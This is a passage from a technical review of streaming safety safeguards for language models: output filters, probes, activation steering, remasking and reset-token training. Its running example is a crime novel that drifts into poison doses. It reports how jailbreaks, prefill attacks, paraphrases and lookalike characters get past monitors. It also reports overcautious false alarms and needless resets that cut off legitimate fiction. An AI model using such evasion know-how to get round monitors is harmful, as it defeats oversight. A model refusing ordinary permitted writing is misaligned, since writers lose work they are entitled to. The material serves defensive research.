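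The proof guarantees that the software follows its rules, but the rules may still miss harmful text. The company's set has only four pairs, and a paraphrase or a lookalike character from another alphabet can get past them. For the thriller, a developer might pair the name of the substance with a pattern for doses. The software would then withhold the aunt's dose if she used the expected words, but not if she said "a spoonful of what the gardener keeps locked up". If she had named the substance in an earlier chunk, the name would already be on the screen. The rule would also cause false alarms because the two patterns can be pages apart. For example, a story that mentions the substance in its first scene and a child's dose of cough syrup in its ninth would trigger it.

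Frost's own example suggests that the way a text is divided into chunks can change the decision, though the paper describes it as irrelevant. Once "color" has appeared, "shapes" breaks no rule if it arrives whole, but if it arrives as "shape" followed by "s", the software blocks the response at "shape". The theorem still holds, because the rereading version makes the same mistake. Holding back unfinished words would probably fix the problem.

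Frost founded the company that makes the system, and the paper reports no independent reproduction. This matters more for the tests than for the proof, which anyone can check.

### Stopping and erasing in Google AI Studio

Complaints about Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Google's Gemini models, give some idea of how writers experience two cruder policies. In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that the safety filter used to stop a response where it triggered and leave the earlier text visible. They said that from around March 10 or 11, 2026, a "Content blocked" notice replaced the whole response. Users described the same change in two other threads, *Content blocked bug* and *New Censorship in Google AI Studio*.

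As an example of the old behavior, one user described a fantasy battle that broke off mid-word. The user just asked the model to continue from that word. Under the new behavior, another user had to record the screen to find out what had disappeared. The recording showed a scene about a young man being freed from an electronic collar, and the last visible words described his relief. A third user said that a prompt about a child eating ice cream in a café with his mother had produced a full response, which then vanished.

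Google doesn't seem to have announced or explained a change. The closest thing to a statement is a reply in the first thread, apparently from someone at the company, who had not seen the change and asked for a recording. This person wrote that AI Studio is generally not a creative writing platform and that the filter seemed to be "working as intended". The thread had 322 replies and was still active on November 20, 2026, according to a list of related topics under a post by forum user Balinor.

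These reports are unusual in coming from people writing ordinary fiction, but they can't show how often the filter was wrong, because people post when something annoys them and in most cases nobody can inspect the deleted text. When the software stops but keeps the text, a novelist loses the end of the scene but can see roughly where the problem lies, reword it and carry on. If it erases everything, she can't see where the problem was, and asking again produces a different scene, which may trigger the filter too. According to *Content blocked bug*, blocked responses also use up tokens, so a paying developer is charged for text that nobody can read.

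### A pause and a second check

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a gentler option for some high-risk uses. When probes detect signs that the model may be about to produce something harmful, the software pauses the stream while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The stream then resumes or ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement.

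In June 2026, OpenAI listed the messages that users might see. One warned that the request needed additional safety checks and could take longer, and another read "This content can't be shown". OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice about a check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* describes stricter treatment for users whom OpenAI suspects of breaking its policies. The software may hold back the stream from the beginning, and if the check fails, the user sees no tokens.

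A pause delays only the responses that trigger it. If 5% of stories trigger one two-second check, the average added wait is 0.1 seconds, while a 50-token buffer delays every story by a second. If the first alarm is false, a novelist waits two seconds but doesn't lose a chapter. However, pausing doesn't remove text already on the screen, so it works best when the first alarm comes before the harmful text. In the thriller, that would mean pausing at the nephew's question.

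The second check also can't help if neither stage recognizes the harm. OpenAI reports that, on a deliberately difficult test set, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 89.7% of high-risk biology content in the model's output and 79.8% of high-risk cybersecurity content. Those cases are quite different from fiction that drifts into harm.

### Handing over to another model

Anthropic's software usually passes a blocked Claude Fable 5 request to a different model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that in the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request goes automatically to the most recent Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time), and the user is told which model handled it. Developers who connect their own programs to Fable 5 through Anthropic's standard interface are told by default that the request was blocked and why, but they can set up a fallback.

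According to a later Anthropic help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice about the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation, and they can edit their message. If the block comes partway through an answer, Anthropic charges for the text already streamed.

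Neither account explains what happens to a half-written answer in the apps. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* does explain this for developers' programs. If a program receives text as a stream and has a fallback, the text already sent is not withdrawn, and the second model continues from it. If the program waits for a complete response, it never receives the partial text, and the second model starts again without seeing it. Anthropic generally advises developers to discard any partial output after a refusal. It says refusals work the same way in Fable 5.2, its current model, as in Fable 5.1.

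After a false alarm, continuing from the partial text is probably the best outcome for a novelist. She keeps her chapter, and at worst the voice changes a little halfway through. But if the alarm is correct, the harmful passage stays and becomes part of the second model's prefix. The second model is then in much the same position as a model in a prefill test, where many older models continued the harmful text. Opus has its own safeguards, but the documentation gives no figures for how it behaves in this position. Starting again avoids the problem but discards the existing chapter.

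The reason for choosing Opus also applies less well to drift. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 because it is less capable in biology and can't help a malicious user as much. This makes sense for research at the edge of what models can do. But an ordinary poisoning doesn't require such expertise, and a weaker model may be just as able to give the dose. In that case, safety depends on whether the second model leaves it out.

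Fable 5's safeguards could affect crime fiction. According to the help page, Anthropic made the safeguards broad on purpose, and toxicology is among the biology topics that often trigger a switch. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch announcement as saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. That average covers all kinds of use, and switches could be much more common for thrillers about pharmacists.

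### Whether to erase or keep the text

The main argument for erasing a response is that part of a harmful answer may be enough to act on. If the partial answer stays in the conversation, the user can also easily get the rest by asking the model to continue. In an earlier guide, *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic told developers to reset the conversation after a refusal, which removes the harmful text from the model's context as well as from the screen.

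Erasing is less useful against someone who wants the dose, because they can save the text as it arrives. The AI Studio user did this with a screen recording, though for innocent reasons. Erasing should work better against drift, because the novelist never wanted the dose and probably hasn't reached it yet. If the text arrives at 50 tokens a second and she reads five a second, she will have read only about 310 tokens when the alarm comes at 62 seconds. Removing the passage also keeps it out of her manuscript, and so away from her readers.

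None of this is a reason to erase the first 2,929 tokens, which are harmless. The software could instead delete a fixed amount of text before the alarm, chosen to be longer than the monitor's usual delay. With no buffer, the options for the pharmacist's chapter compare as follows:

| Action at token 3,100 | Harmful tokens left | Acceptable tokens lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and keep the text | 171 | 0 |
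| Hand over and continue from the text | 171 | 0 |
| Erase the whole response | 0 | 2,929 |
| Delete the last 300 tokens | 0 | 129 |

Deleting the last 300 tokens looks clearly best here only because the monitor reacted within 300 tokens. If it had taken 400, the start of the aunt's answer would have stayed. A developer could reasonably accept that risk for a household poison but still erase the whole response for a nerve agent. In most fiction, false alarms are likely to outnumber real ones, and with the shorter deletion the writer would lose a few paragraphs to each one instead of a chapter.

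## Intervening during generation without retraining the model

Deleting a harmful passage doesn't stop the model from writing it again. Developers who run a model themselves can also intervene in its computation while it writes, without changing its weights, by making it reconsider its answer or by editing the activations that produce the next token. With diffusion models, which fill in a whole response over several passes, software can also blank out words the model has already chosen.

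### A new turn in the middle of an answer

Chat models receive a conversation as one long text in which special markers show whose turn it is. In ordinary safety training, refusals come right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. *Any-Depth Alignment*, which researchers at ByteDance and three universities published in October 2025, uses this pattern. If the marker prompts a model to decide whether to refuse, inserting it again partway through an answer should make the model decide again, with the answer so far as context.

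The first version of the method works in a side branch. At intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the state of the response, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens there. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software sends the refusal to the user and ends the response. Otherwise it discards the branch and the main response continues. For the 4,000-token version of the pharmacist's chapter, 40 checks would add at most 800 tokens, or 20%.

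The second version doesn't wait for the model to write anything. It reads the activation h at one token of the inserted marker and calculates

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The software halts the response if this probe classifies it as harmful. Only the weights w and the constant b need training. The researchers used 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful answers, cut each one off at 500 tokens and recorded the activation every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 examples. On separate validation data, the probe was right more than 99.5% of the time across the model families they tried. A probe on the last token the model had written did substantially worse. A plausible reason is that the activation at an ordinary word mainly helps predict the next word, while the activation at the marker must summarize the conversation for the model to begin a suitable reply.

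Right after the request, the activations for harmful and harmless cases overlapped, but they separated as the answers grew longer. This is encouraging for detecting drift because it suggests that the probe responds to the answer as well as the request. However, all the harmful training answers came from one GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with anything, while the harmless ones came from two public collections, so some of the accuracy may reflect differences in style.

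Like other probes, this one takes little compute. A check took about 25 milliseconds however long the response was, so 40 checks would take about a second. A separate classifier that reread a 10,000-token response took nearly 500 milliseconds for a single check.

### Tests with long harmful openings

For the prefill tests, the same fine-tuned GPT model answered harmful requests from four public test sets, at an average length of more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers then gave other models the request and the first part of an answer. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens, along with results on harmless XSTest prompts:

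| Method | Harmful answers refused or flagged | XSTest prompts refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Training to refuse mid-answer | 47–61% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer was harmful | 95–99% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91–95% | 1.3% |
| Marker and short branch | 79–94% | 6.2% |
| Marker and probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The first two rows count the model's own refusals, and the others count alarms from the added checks. The model's 14% refusal rate would presumably remain after adding the probe, so the probe's 0.4% alarm rate doesn't mean that users would get fewer refusals than before. On seven ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the probe flagged at most 1.8% of responses.

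Asking Gemma about its own answer caught more harm than the branch did, but it also raised more than three times as many false alarms on XSTest. The results varied by model. Against four kinds of adversarial prompt, the average attack success rate on Gemma was 0.5% with the question and 19.5% with the branch. On Qwen2.5-7B the branch did better, with a rate of 31.5% compared with 62.5% for the question. With the probe, the rate was 2.0% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen. Each model wrote its own harmful text in these tests, which makes it less likely that the probe had only learned the style of one GPT model. But the researchers counted an attack as stopped if any check raised an alarm, however much harmful text the model had already written.

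The probe stayed close to 100% in prefill tests as deep as 2,500 tokens. It can't run on a model whose activations are hidden, so the researchers tested only the branch version on Claude Sonnet 4. At greater depths, Sonnet 4 refused in about 0% to 15% of cases without the extra marker and in at least 90% with it.

Leaving the weights alone can also make a safeguard hold up better when the model is later fine-tuned. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the refusal rate of the Gemma model trained to refuse mid-answer fell from 90% to 10% at a depth of 100 tokens. The probe stayed above 99% after 1,000 such steps. It was less reliable against adversarial prompts. One kind of attack succeeded 2% of the time before fine-tuning and 50% of the time after 500 steps.

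The tested models range from Llama 2 (2023) to gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 4 (both 2025), and all are well behind today's best. More recently, *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) studied four small models, including Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B. It measured how strongly their activations pointed towards words of refusal, such as "sorry", and words about harm, such as "dangerous". Both signals weakened as a harmful prefix grew longer. The refusal signal fell to the level found in harmless responses, but the harm signal stayed above that level. So the central observation behind the marker method, that a model's activations still show harm after it has stopped refusing, seems to hold in newer models too.

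Yang and colleagues use this to restore the refusal signal directly. Their software records both signals just before the response begins, then adjusts the activations whenever the refusal signal falls below a target based on those readings. It first checks whether the request looked risky:

g = average over selected layers of max(refusal signal, harm signal)

If g is below a threshold, the software leaves the whole response alone. This keeps it from interfering with harmless requests but makes the method unsuitable for correcting drift. A request for a tense chapter would presumably give a low g, and the software would not check again during the response.

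### A refusal in the middle of a thriller

The marker method keeps checking, so it could in principle catch the pharmacist's chapter. By the check after token 3,000, the aunt has spent 71 tokens answering her nephew. If the branch produces a refusal, the novelist sees almost 3,000 tokens of story, part of a poisoning method, and then a sentence such as "I can't help with that." This repair is crude because it ends a chapter she had every right to ask for, and it doesn't remove the 71 tokens unless the software has held them back. A developer could instead use the refusal as a signal to delete the aunt's answer and let the model try again, but *Any-Depth Alignment* didn't test this.

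The model also might not refuse. With no harmful request to decline, it might use its new turn to introduce the next scene. The probe doesn't depend on what the model writes in the branch, but its training examples were never more than 500 tokens deep. The harmful ones were answers from a model fine-tuned to comply. A chapter with 2,929 harmless tokens followed by 71 harmful ones is very different from any of those examples.

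A probe could also stop harmless crime fiction by mistake. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five models to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, then tested them on 70 pairs of requests about the same subject. One request in each pair was harmful and the other legitimate, as with deploying malware and analysing it for a company under attack. The probes gave the harmful request the higher score in roughly 83% to 93% of pairs. But with the thresholds chosen on the original data, they flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests along with 94% to 100% of the harmful ones.

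The same probes rarely flagged XSTest prompts, so a low false-alarm rate on XSTest, like the marker probe's 0.4%, is weak evidence that a probe would let a detailed murder scene through. The other types of classifier Schwarz tried blocked fewer harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. He also trained new probes on the matched pairs for three models. These probes could distinguish harmful from harmless requests, so the activations contained the necessary information.

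*False Sense of Security* (2025) found a similar weakness. Its probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar kinds of data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar ones. Both studies tested user prompts, so they don't directly measure how a probe would treat a story. They do suggest that it would be better to train a probe on pairs of chapters that differ only in whether the aunt gives usable instructions.

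### Editing concepts as the model writes

*TRACE*, a method from October 2026, tries to change what the model writes next instead of ending the response. It begins by sorting activations into a codebook of 800 recurring patterns, which its developers call concepts. Each token belongs to the concept whose vector is closest to its encoded activation:

c_t = the j that minimizes ‖z_t − e_j‖²

Here z_t is the encoded activation and e_j is the vector for concept j. Training optimizes the vectors to preserve enough information to reconstruct the model's activations four layers later, and to represent harmful and safe responses with different concepts.

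The developers then estimate how closely each concept is associated with harm. If it appears in N training responses, H of them harmful, and r is the overall share of harmful responses, the estimate is

p = (H + 10r) / (N + 10)

The added tens stop a concept that appears only a few times from getting an extreme value. Suppose a third of all training responses are harmful and a concept appears in 40 of them, 30 of which are harmful. Then p is 0.67. The harm score rescales p so that the overall rate becomes 0 and the maximum becomes 1, which gives this concept a score of 0.5. Any concept with a score above 0 counts as harmful.

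To detect harm, a small recurrent network reads each activation with its concept and estimates a hazard q_t, roughly the risk added by that token. TRACE combines the hazards into a running total:

R_t = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_t)

An alarm goes off when R_t passes 0.5. The network learns only from labels for whole responses, so the alarm doesn't mark where the harm begins.

The developers tested TRACE with three models of about 8 billion parameters on two sets of responses, WildGuard and S-Eval. During streaming, its F1 was between 73% and 84% on WildGuard and between 92% and 96% on S-Eval, and it flagged 3% to 8% of safe responses. It beat Kelp, an earlier monitor that also reads activations, in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The concepts contributed little to this accuracy, since adding them to the raw activations changed F1 by at most 0.7 percentage points in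 tests on one model. They are useful mainly because developers can inspect what triggered an alarm and use the same concepts for editing.

### False alarms in long safe responses

R_t can never fall, so it has the same weakness as a count of flagged tokens that never resets. With a constant hazard of 0.0002 per token, the running risk is only 6% after 300 tokens but passes 50% at about token 3,466, so a safe 4,000-token chapter would trigger an alarm. The real hazard varies from token to token, though, and the network could learn to keep it very low in ordinary prose.

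To see how length affected real results, the developers sorted the harmful and safe responses separately by length and divided each group into fifths. They set the threshold so that no more than 5% of safe validation responses triggered an alarm. TRACE caught more harmful responses than Kelp in 24 of 30 comparisons. On S-Eval, though, the longest fifth of safe responses produced most of the false alarms from both methods. The false-alarm rate for that fifth was therefore more than 2.5 times the average, so an overall rate of 5% would mean a rate above 12.5% for the longest safe responses.

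Kelp doesn't add up risks, but its streaming score can't fall either, because it is the highest value reached so far. Results on WildGuard varied more with length. Both detectors read at most 4,096 tokens of a response, and TRACE read only 2,048, about half of the pharmacist's chapter.

False alarms are also a concern for long fiction, such as a crime story, because of its framing as well as its length. When the developers examined one model's errors on WildGuard, they found that wrongly flagged responses often had the fictional, educational or instructional framing that also appears in harmful ones.

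### Steering the continuation

TRACE edits activations without waiting for an alarm. Before generation, the developers pair each harmful concept with the harmless one whose average activation is closest. When a new token falls under a harmful concept, the software turns its activation towards the difference between the two averages. It turns the activation by a fraction λ · g of the angle between the activation and that difference, where λ sets the overall strength and g is the concept's harm score divided by the highest score of any concept. With λ = 0.75, g = 0.5 and an angle of 80 degrees, the activation turns by 30 degrees. The model then uses the edited activation to predict the next token.

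The tests compared new responses with and without editing. Attack success here means the share of harmful responses to prompts that had previously led to one, and the refusal figures cover prompts whose original responses were safe:

| Model and test set | Attack success | Refusals on safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WildGuard | 87.3% → 30.6% | 24.8% → 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, S-Eval | 63.4% → 6.2% | 55.7% → 55.5% |
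| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 85.4% → 59.2% | 30.7% → 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, S-Eval | 76.6% → 11.0% | 84.8% → 85.6% |
| InternLM3-8B, WildGuard | 84.1% → 43.5% | 23.3% → 23.4% |
| InternLM3-8B, S-Eval | 79.5% → 24.9% | 50.2% → 51.4% |

A simpler method, which pushes every activation towards refusal, cut attack success to zero but made the models refuse at least 92% of the safe cases. TRACE is far more selective and increased generation time by only about 3%.

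Damaged text may explain part of the drop in attack success, as the developers acknowledge. They scored repetition on a scale from 0 for badly broken text to 1 for text in which no three-word phrase repeats. On harmful WildGuard prompts, Qwen averaged 0.82 with weak editing but 0.51 at the strength they chose, and Llama averaged 0.39 at its chosen strength. Three of the six chosen settings failed one of the developers' own quality limits. The judge also read only about the first 512 tokens of each response, so it would have missed harm that began later.

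TRACE can edit safe text even when refusal rates stay stable. In a closer look at Qwen on WildGuard, it edited 1,081 of 1,441 safe responses, changing about 11% of the activations in a typical one. At that rate, it would edit about 440 tokens of the pharmacist's chapter. The novelist might not notice, but refusal rates don't measure whether the dialogue became flatter or more repetitive.

The edits might also push the story in the wrong direction. In 22 of the harmful responses, TRACE moved activations from a concept called "Fictional narrative framing for harmful content" towards one called "Refusal of harmful requests". Another language model chose these names after training. For a thriller, a more useful target would be a character who avoids the question. TRACE's targets come from its training data, so if that data included enough stories in which somebody almost explains a crime and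 then doesn't, the nearest harmless concept might be an evasive line of dialogue instead of a refusal.

### Blanking out words and filling them in again

On each pass, diffusion language models such as LLaDA and Dream predict a token for every blank, or mask, using the text on both sides, and the software keeps some of the predictions. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Strike Back*, describe the standard rule. If α is the expected share of positions already filled before a pass and α′ is the share expected after it, each remaining blank is filled with probability

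(α′ − α) / (1 − α)

Going from 50% to 60% filled, for example, means filling each blank with a probability of 20%. The software leaves filled positions unchanged. A standard masked diffusion model can therefore write the end of a sentence before the beginning, but it can't change a word after writing it.

Remasking removes this restriction by turning chosen tokens back into blanks, so that the model predicts them again with more of the surrounding text in place. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) credits ReMDM with pioneering the idea. Uniform-state diffusion models have no blanks, and any token can change on any pass.

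The software still has to choose which words to reopen. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) blanks a word when the model gives it a low probability in its current context:

remask if P(current token | current text) < τ

This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but harmful text doesn't always look like a mistake. Once the nephew has asked for the dose, an accurate dose may fit the context very well, so remasking for safety needs a detector that checks for harm.

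*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, May 2026) describes a system that detects and corrects harmful drift while a diffusion language model is writing. The models wrote up to 128 tokens in blocks of 32. After the first block, a classifier with about 4,000 parameters estimated the risk of harm from the average activation of the block's tokens. If the estimated risk was high enough, the software blanked out the whole block and 80% of the user's prompt. The model then filled in the blanks while the software steered its activations towards safe responses. The steering was stronger when the activations looked more harmful, and it affected only positions that were still blank.

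As a detector, the classifier was excellent, with an AUROC of 0.988 on LLaDA and 0.992 on Dream. The effect on attack success was much less consistent. These are the results for one set of 100 harmful requests, averaged over two automatic judges:

| Type of attack | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Text added to the prompt | 32.7% → 0.7% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Persuasive rewording | 6.2% → 4.2% | 19.8% → 15.8% |
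| Attack designed for diffusion models | 85.5% → 63.4% | 35.8% → 36.0% |

Much of the benefit on LLaDA came from blanking out the prompt. When Lee and colleagues left the prompt intact but still remasked and steered the response, the attack designed for diffusion models succeeded 82.0% of the time, only slightly less than the original 85.5%. So rewriting the response was not enough while the request for the same content remained in the prompt. With a drifting story, the request is harmless and the pressure comes from the story itself, so these results don't show whether rewriting one passage would work.

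The timing of the check mattered too. On Dream, the same attack succeeded 59.3% of the time when the check came a quarter of the way through and 76% when it came at the end. In the main tests, with the same judge, the attack succeeded 64.3% of the time against the undefended model, so a late correction may have been worse than none, unless the settings differed. On LLaDA, checking after every block instead of only the first reduced attack success from 59.3% to 52.6% but raised the extra computation from 19.5% to 39.4%. Lee and colleagues concluded that a single check was the better compromise.

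If a novelist asked for a 4,000-token chapter, a single check after 32 tokens would cover 0.8% of the text, little more than an opening description of rain on a shop window. Checking every block could find harm that appears later, but the software would then need to leave most of the prompt intact, because blanking out 80% of the novelist's request would remove much of what she had asked for.

A method that judges each position separately seems better suited to her chapter. Yusuf and colleagues calculate the average activation for harmful responses and for safe ones, and intervene only where a position's activation is closer to the harmful average. If m is the midpoint between the two averages and v is the direction from safe to harmful, this means

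(h − m) · v > 0

At those positions, the software steers the model's predictions away from a set of unsafe examples. It can steer only the blanks in masked models, but it can change any word in uniform-state models. In tests on unsafe continuations and adversarial prompts, Yusuf and colleagues report a better balance between safety, text quality and computation than existing methods.

In principle, a diffusion model could repair the pharmacist's chapter if the software blanked out only the aunt's answer and the model wrote a new one that fitted both the nephew's question and the scene that follows. But the gap has room for exactly 250 tokens because the positions around it are fixed, and "She told him, and he wished he had not asked" needs far fewer. Also, if the ending mentions what the aunt revealed, the model may use it to reconstruct the dose.

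## Training a model to discard its answer and start again

Steering and remasking leave the model's weights unchanged, so added software has to decide when to intervene. Developers can instead train the model to decide this itself. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the first paper to describe a full method for doing so. The researchers, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, trained two small models to abandon an answer that had become unsafe and write a new one from the beginning. They presented the work at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2025.

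They reasoned that developers can't foresee every harmful request, and that it may be easier for a model to recognize harm after writing some text than to prevent it from the outset. This reasoning applies well to drift, since nothing in the request for the pharmacist's chapter looks harmful. However, all of their safety tests used openly harmful prompts.

### A token that means "start again"

The method adds a reset token to the model's vocabulary. The model gives this token a probability at every step, as it does any other token, so the model acts as its own streaming monitor. If the model writes the token, the software returns only the text after it. Otherwise, the user gets the whole response.

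In the original design, the software removes the discarded text after the model has finished writing. Because a reset can come at any point, a product that streams text would have to hold back the whole response or show readers text that might then disappear.

The discarded text disappears for the user but stays in the model's context during the second attempt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this can help the model write a safer answer.

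The training examples contain at most one reset each. An earlier method used a backspace token that could appear any number of times, but Zhang and colleagues wanted a behaviour that ordinary SFT and DPO could teach. If the model resets more than once, the software keeps the text after the last reset.

### Learning from harmful openings

The researchers built each training example from a request x, a safe response y⁺ and an unsafe response y⁻. Safety datasets often contain both because people have compared them, but ordinary SFT leaves out the unsafe one. The researchers cut the unsafe response at random points until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the opening unsafe. They wanted an opening long enough to show signs of harm but short enough to avoid wasting many tokens before the model reset.

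In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks where to hide cocaine at work. The model learns to follow the unsafe opening "Maybe try hiding" with the reset token and a refusal.

This search finds an unsafe opening, but not necessarily the shortest one. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and the classifier would judge any opening of 20 tokens or more unsafe. If the search is equally likely to choose any length from 20 to 200 tokens, the chosen opening will average 110 tokens, 90 more than necessary. The model therefore learns to reset after the answer becomes unsafe, but not always promptly.

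For each example, the SFT loss has two parts:

loss = −log P(reset, y⁺ | x, opening of y⁻) − log P(y⁺ | x)

The first part teaches the model to reset and answer safely after a harmful opening. The second is ordinary training on the safe response. The harmful opening appears only to the right of the bar, so the model reads it but isn't trained to write it. If the loss also covered the opening, training would make "Maybe try hiding" a more likely reply to such requests, and the model could learn to start harmful answers just to abandon them.

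### Learning when to reset

After SFT, the researchers used DPO with two kinds of preference pair:

| Aim | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage useful resets | Opening of y⁻, reset, y⁺ | All of y⁻ |
| Discourage needless resets | All of y⁺ | Opening of y⁺, reset, y⁻ |

If w is the preferred response and l the rejected one, the standard DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β · [log(P(w) / P_ref(w)) − log(P(l) / P_ref(l))])

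Here P_ref is the probability under the model before DPO, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point.

Both responses in a pair begin with the same opening, so the probabilities of its tokens cancel out of the loss. In the first kind of pair, the loss therefore only compares resetting with continuing the harmful answer from the same point. This means DPO doesn't directly reward the harmful opening either, and its training signal applies wherever the opening is cut off, even deep in the response.

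In the second kind of pair, the rejected response contains two mistakes, a needless reset and the unsafe answer that follows. The model can reduce the loss by making only the unsafe answer less likely. A cleaner comparison would pair a safe response with one that resets needlessly and then gives another safe response. Zhang and colleagues mention this option but didn't try it.

### What the training achieved

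The researchers started from the base versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B because the assistant versions had already received extensive safety training. They trained them on 12,260 general pairs from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and 1,367 safety pairs from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. In early experiments, an equal mix of general and safety data had made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer. The researchers also trained comparison models on the same data without resets.

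The test set had 1,033 harmful prompts from four public collections. The models always chose the most likely next token, and Llama Guard 2 judged the final answers. MT-Bench is a test of general helpfulness with a maximum score of ten.

| Model and training | Harmful answers | Prompts with a reset | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ordinary SFT | 10.6% | none | 5.05 |
| Gemma, reset SFT | 9.0% | 2.4% | 4.88 |
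| Gemma, ordinary SFT and DPO | 10.8% | none | 5.20 |
| Gemma, reset SFT and DPO | 6.1% | 60.6% | 4.96 |
| Llama, ordinary SFT | 5.3% | none | 6.67 |
| Llama, reset SFT | 4.8% | 0.2% | 6.82 |
| Llama, ordinary SFT and DPO | 5.2% | none | 6.68 |
| Llama, reset SFT and DPO | 1.5% | 49.9% | 7.12 |

With both stages of training, resets cut the number of harmful answers from 54 to 15 for Llama and from 112 to 63 for Gemma. In both the earlier and published versions, Zhang and colleagues' abstract gives Llama's drop as 6.1% to 1.5%, but the results table lists Llama's starting rate as 5.2% and 6.1% as Gemma's rate after reset training. Llama's rate therefore fell by a factor of about three and a half, not four.

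Llama Guard 2 helped select the training data and also graded the results, which weakens this evidence. If it misses some kind of harm, the training probably won't cover that harm and the test won't count it.

The benefit was larger when the models sampled their tokens at random, as assistants usually do. Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.2% to 14.4% without resets and from 1.5% to 2.8% with them. Gemma's rose from 10.8% to 25.2% without resets and from 6.1% to 7.6% with them. Random sampling can start a harmful answer by chance, and a reset gives the model a chance to recover. On average, a single answer from a model with resets was less likely to be harmful than the safer of two answers from a model without them.

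Repeated sampling still exposed many failures. When the researchers drew ten answers to each prompt, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 66% of prompts without resets and 16% with them. Gemma did so for more than 80% of prompts without resets and 39% with them.

In prefill tests, reset training reduced the attack success rate from 85.0% to 2.6% for Llama and from 50.4% to 11.6% for Gemma. Against three automated attacks, including one designed to prevent resets, success rates fell from 62.5–84% to 16.5–60%.

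### Why SFT alone barely helped

After reset SFT, Llama gave 50 harmful answers instead of 55, a difference that could easily be chance. It reset on only two of the 1,033 prompts. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result to how rarely the models reset, but don't explain why resets were so rare.

After SFT, Llama reset in 66.7% of prefill tests and Gemma in 56.7%, so both had learned something about resetting. Yet Llama reset in almost none of the 50 harmful answers it wrote itself. A developer who had run only prefill tests would have greatly overestimated its ability to correct its own text. Prefill tests may therefore not reliably predict how models will handle drift, where they write every token themselves.

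One plausible explanation is that SFT made the reset token more likely, but not likely enough for the model to choose it. Suppose the model gives the reset token a probability of 40% and the next word of the harmful answer 45%. If it always chooses the more likely token, it will never reset at that point. DPO compares the two continuations directly and pushes their probabilities apart, so it can turn a modest preference into a decisive one. The models may also have been slower to recognize harm in their own wording, because the harmful openings in the training data came from an existing dataset.

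### Needless resets and delay

After DPO, Llama reset on half of the harmful prompts, although the version without resets had given harmful answers to only 5% of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these resets were false alarms. In one published example, the model refuses a request, discards the refusal and then refuses again. In another, which they present as a correct reset, the model had only suggested that the user write a fake-news tutorial themselves before it reset. The model also missed real harm. When asked to write to an actor, it wrote a message threatening her career and never reset.

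Developers can adjust how readily the model resets without retraining it. They add a number b, called a logit bias, to the reset token's logit. If its probability was p, it becomes

p′ = p · e^b / (1 − p + p · e^b)

A bias of −5 lowers a reset probability of 99.9% to 87%, but one of 50% to 0.7%. It therefore blocks most doubtful resets and keeps most confident ones. In the tests, this setting kept safety at a similar level and removed most of the delay.

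A bias of −20 roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers, to about 3%. If the bias blocked nearly all resets, only about 3% of Llama's first drafts would have ended up harmful, yet the model with no bias discarded drafts on 50% of prompts. On that assumption, more than nine in ten resets discarded a draft that would have turned out safe, and part of the improvement over the original 5.2% came from safer first drafts rather than resets.

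Without a bias, the first useful token on harmful prompts arrived about a second later on average, and useful tokens per second fell by about 12%. Throughput hardly changed on ordinary requests because resets were so rare.

Resetting added little overhead partly because the models usually reset early. If half of the responses contain a reset and 12% of all tokens are discarded, the average discarded draft is about a quarter as long as a typical response. A reset three quarters of the way through a long story would waste many more tokens.

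### Later comparisons

No independent group seems to have repeated the full experiment, but two later papers compared resetting with other methods. The more useful comparison is by Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, in a version from August 2026. Two of its researchers had also worked on the original reset method. They applied reset training to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and compared it with SFT and a standard form of RL. The first four rows show the share of responses judged safe, and the last shows the share of harmless requests that the model answered:

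| Test | SFT | Reset training | Standard RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 73.5% | 84.4% | 96.8% |
| The same requests with harmful reasoning inserted | 57.5% | 67.5% | 79.2% |
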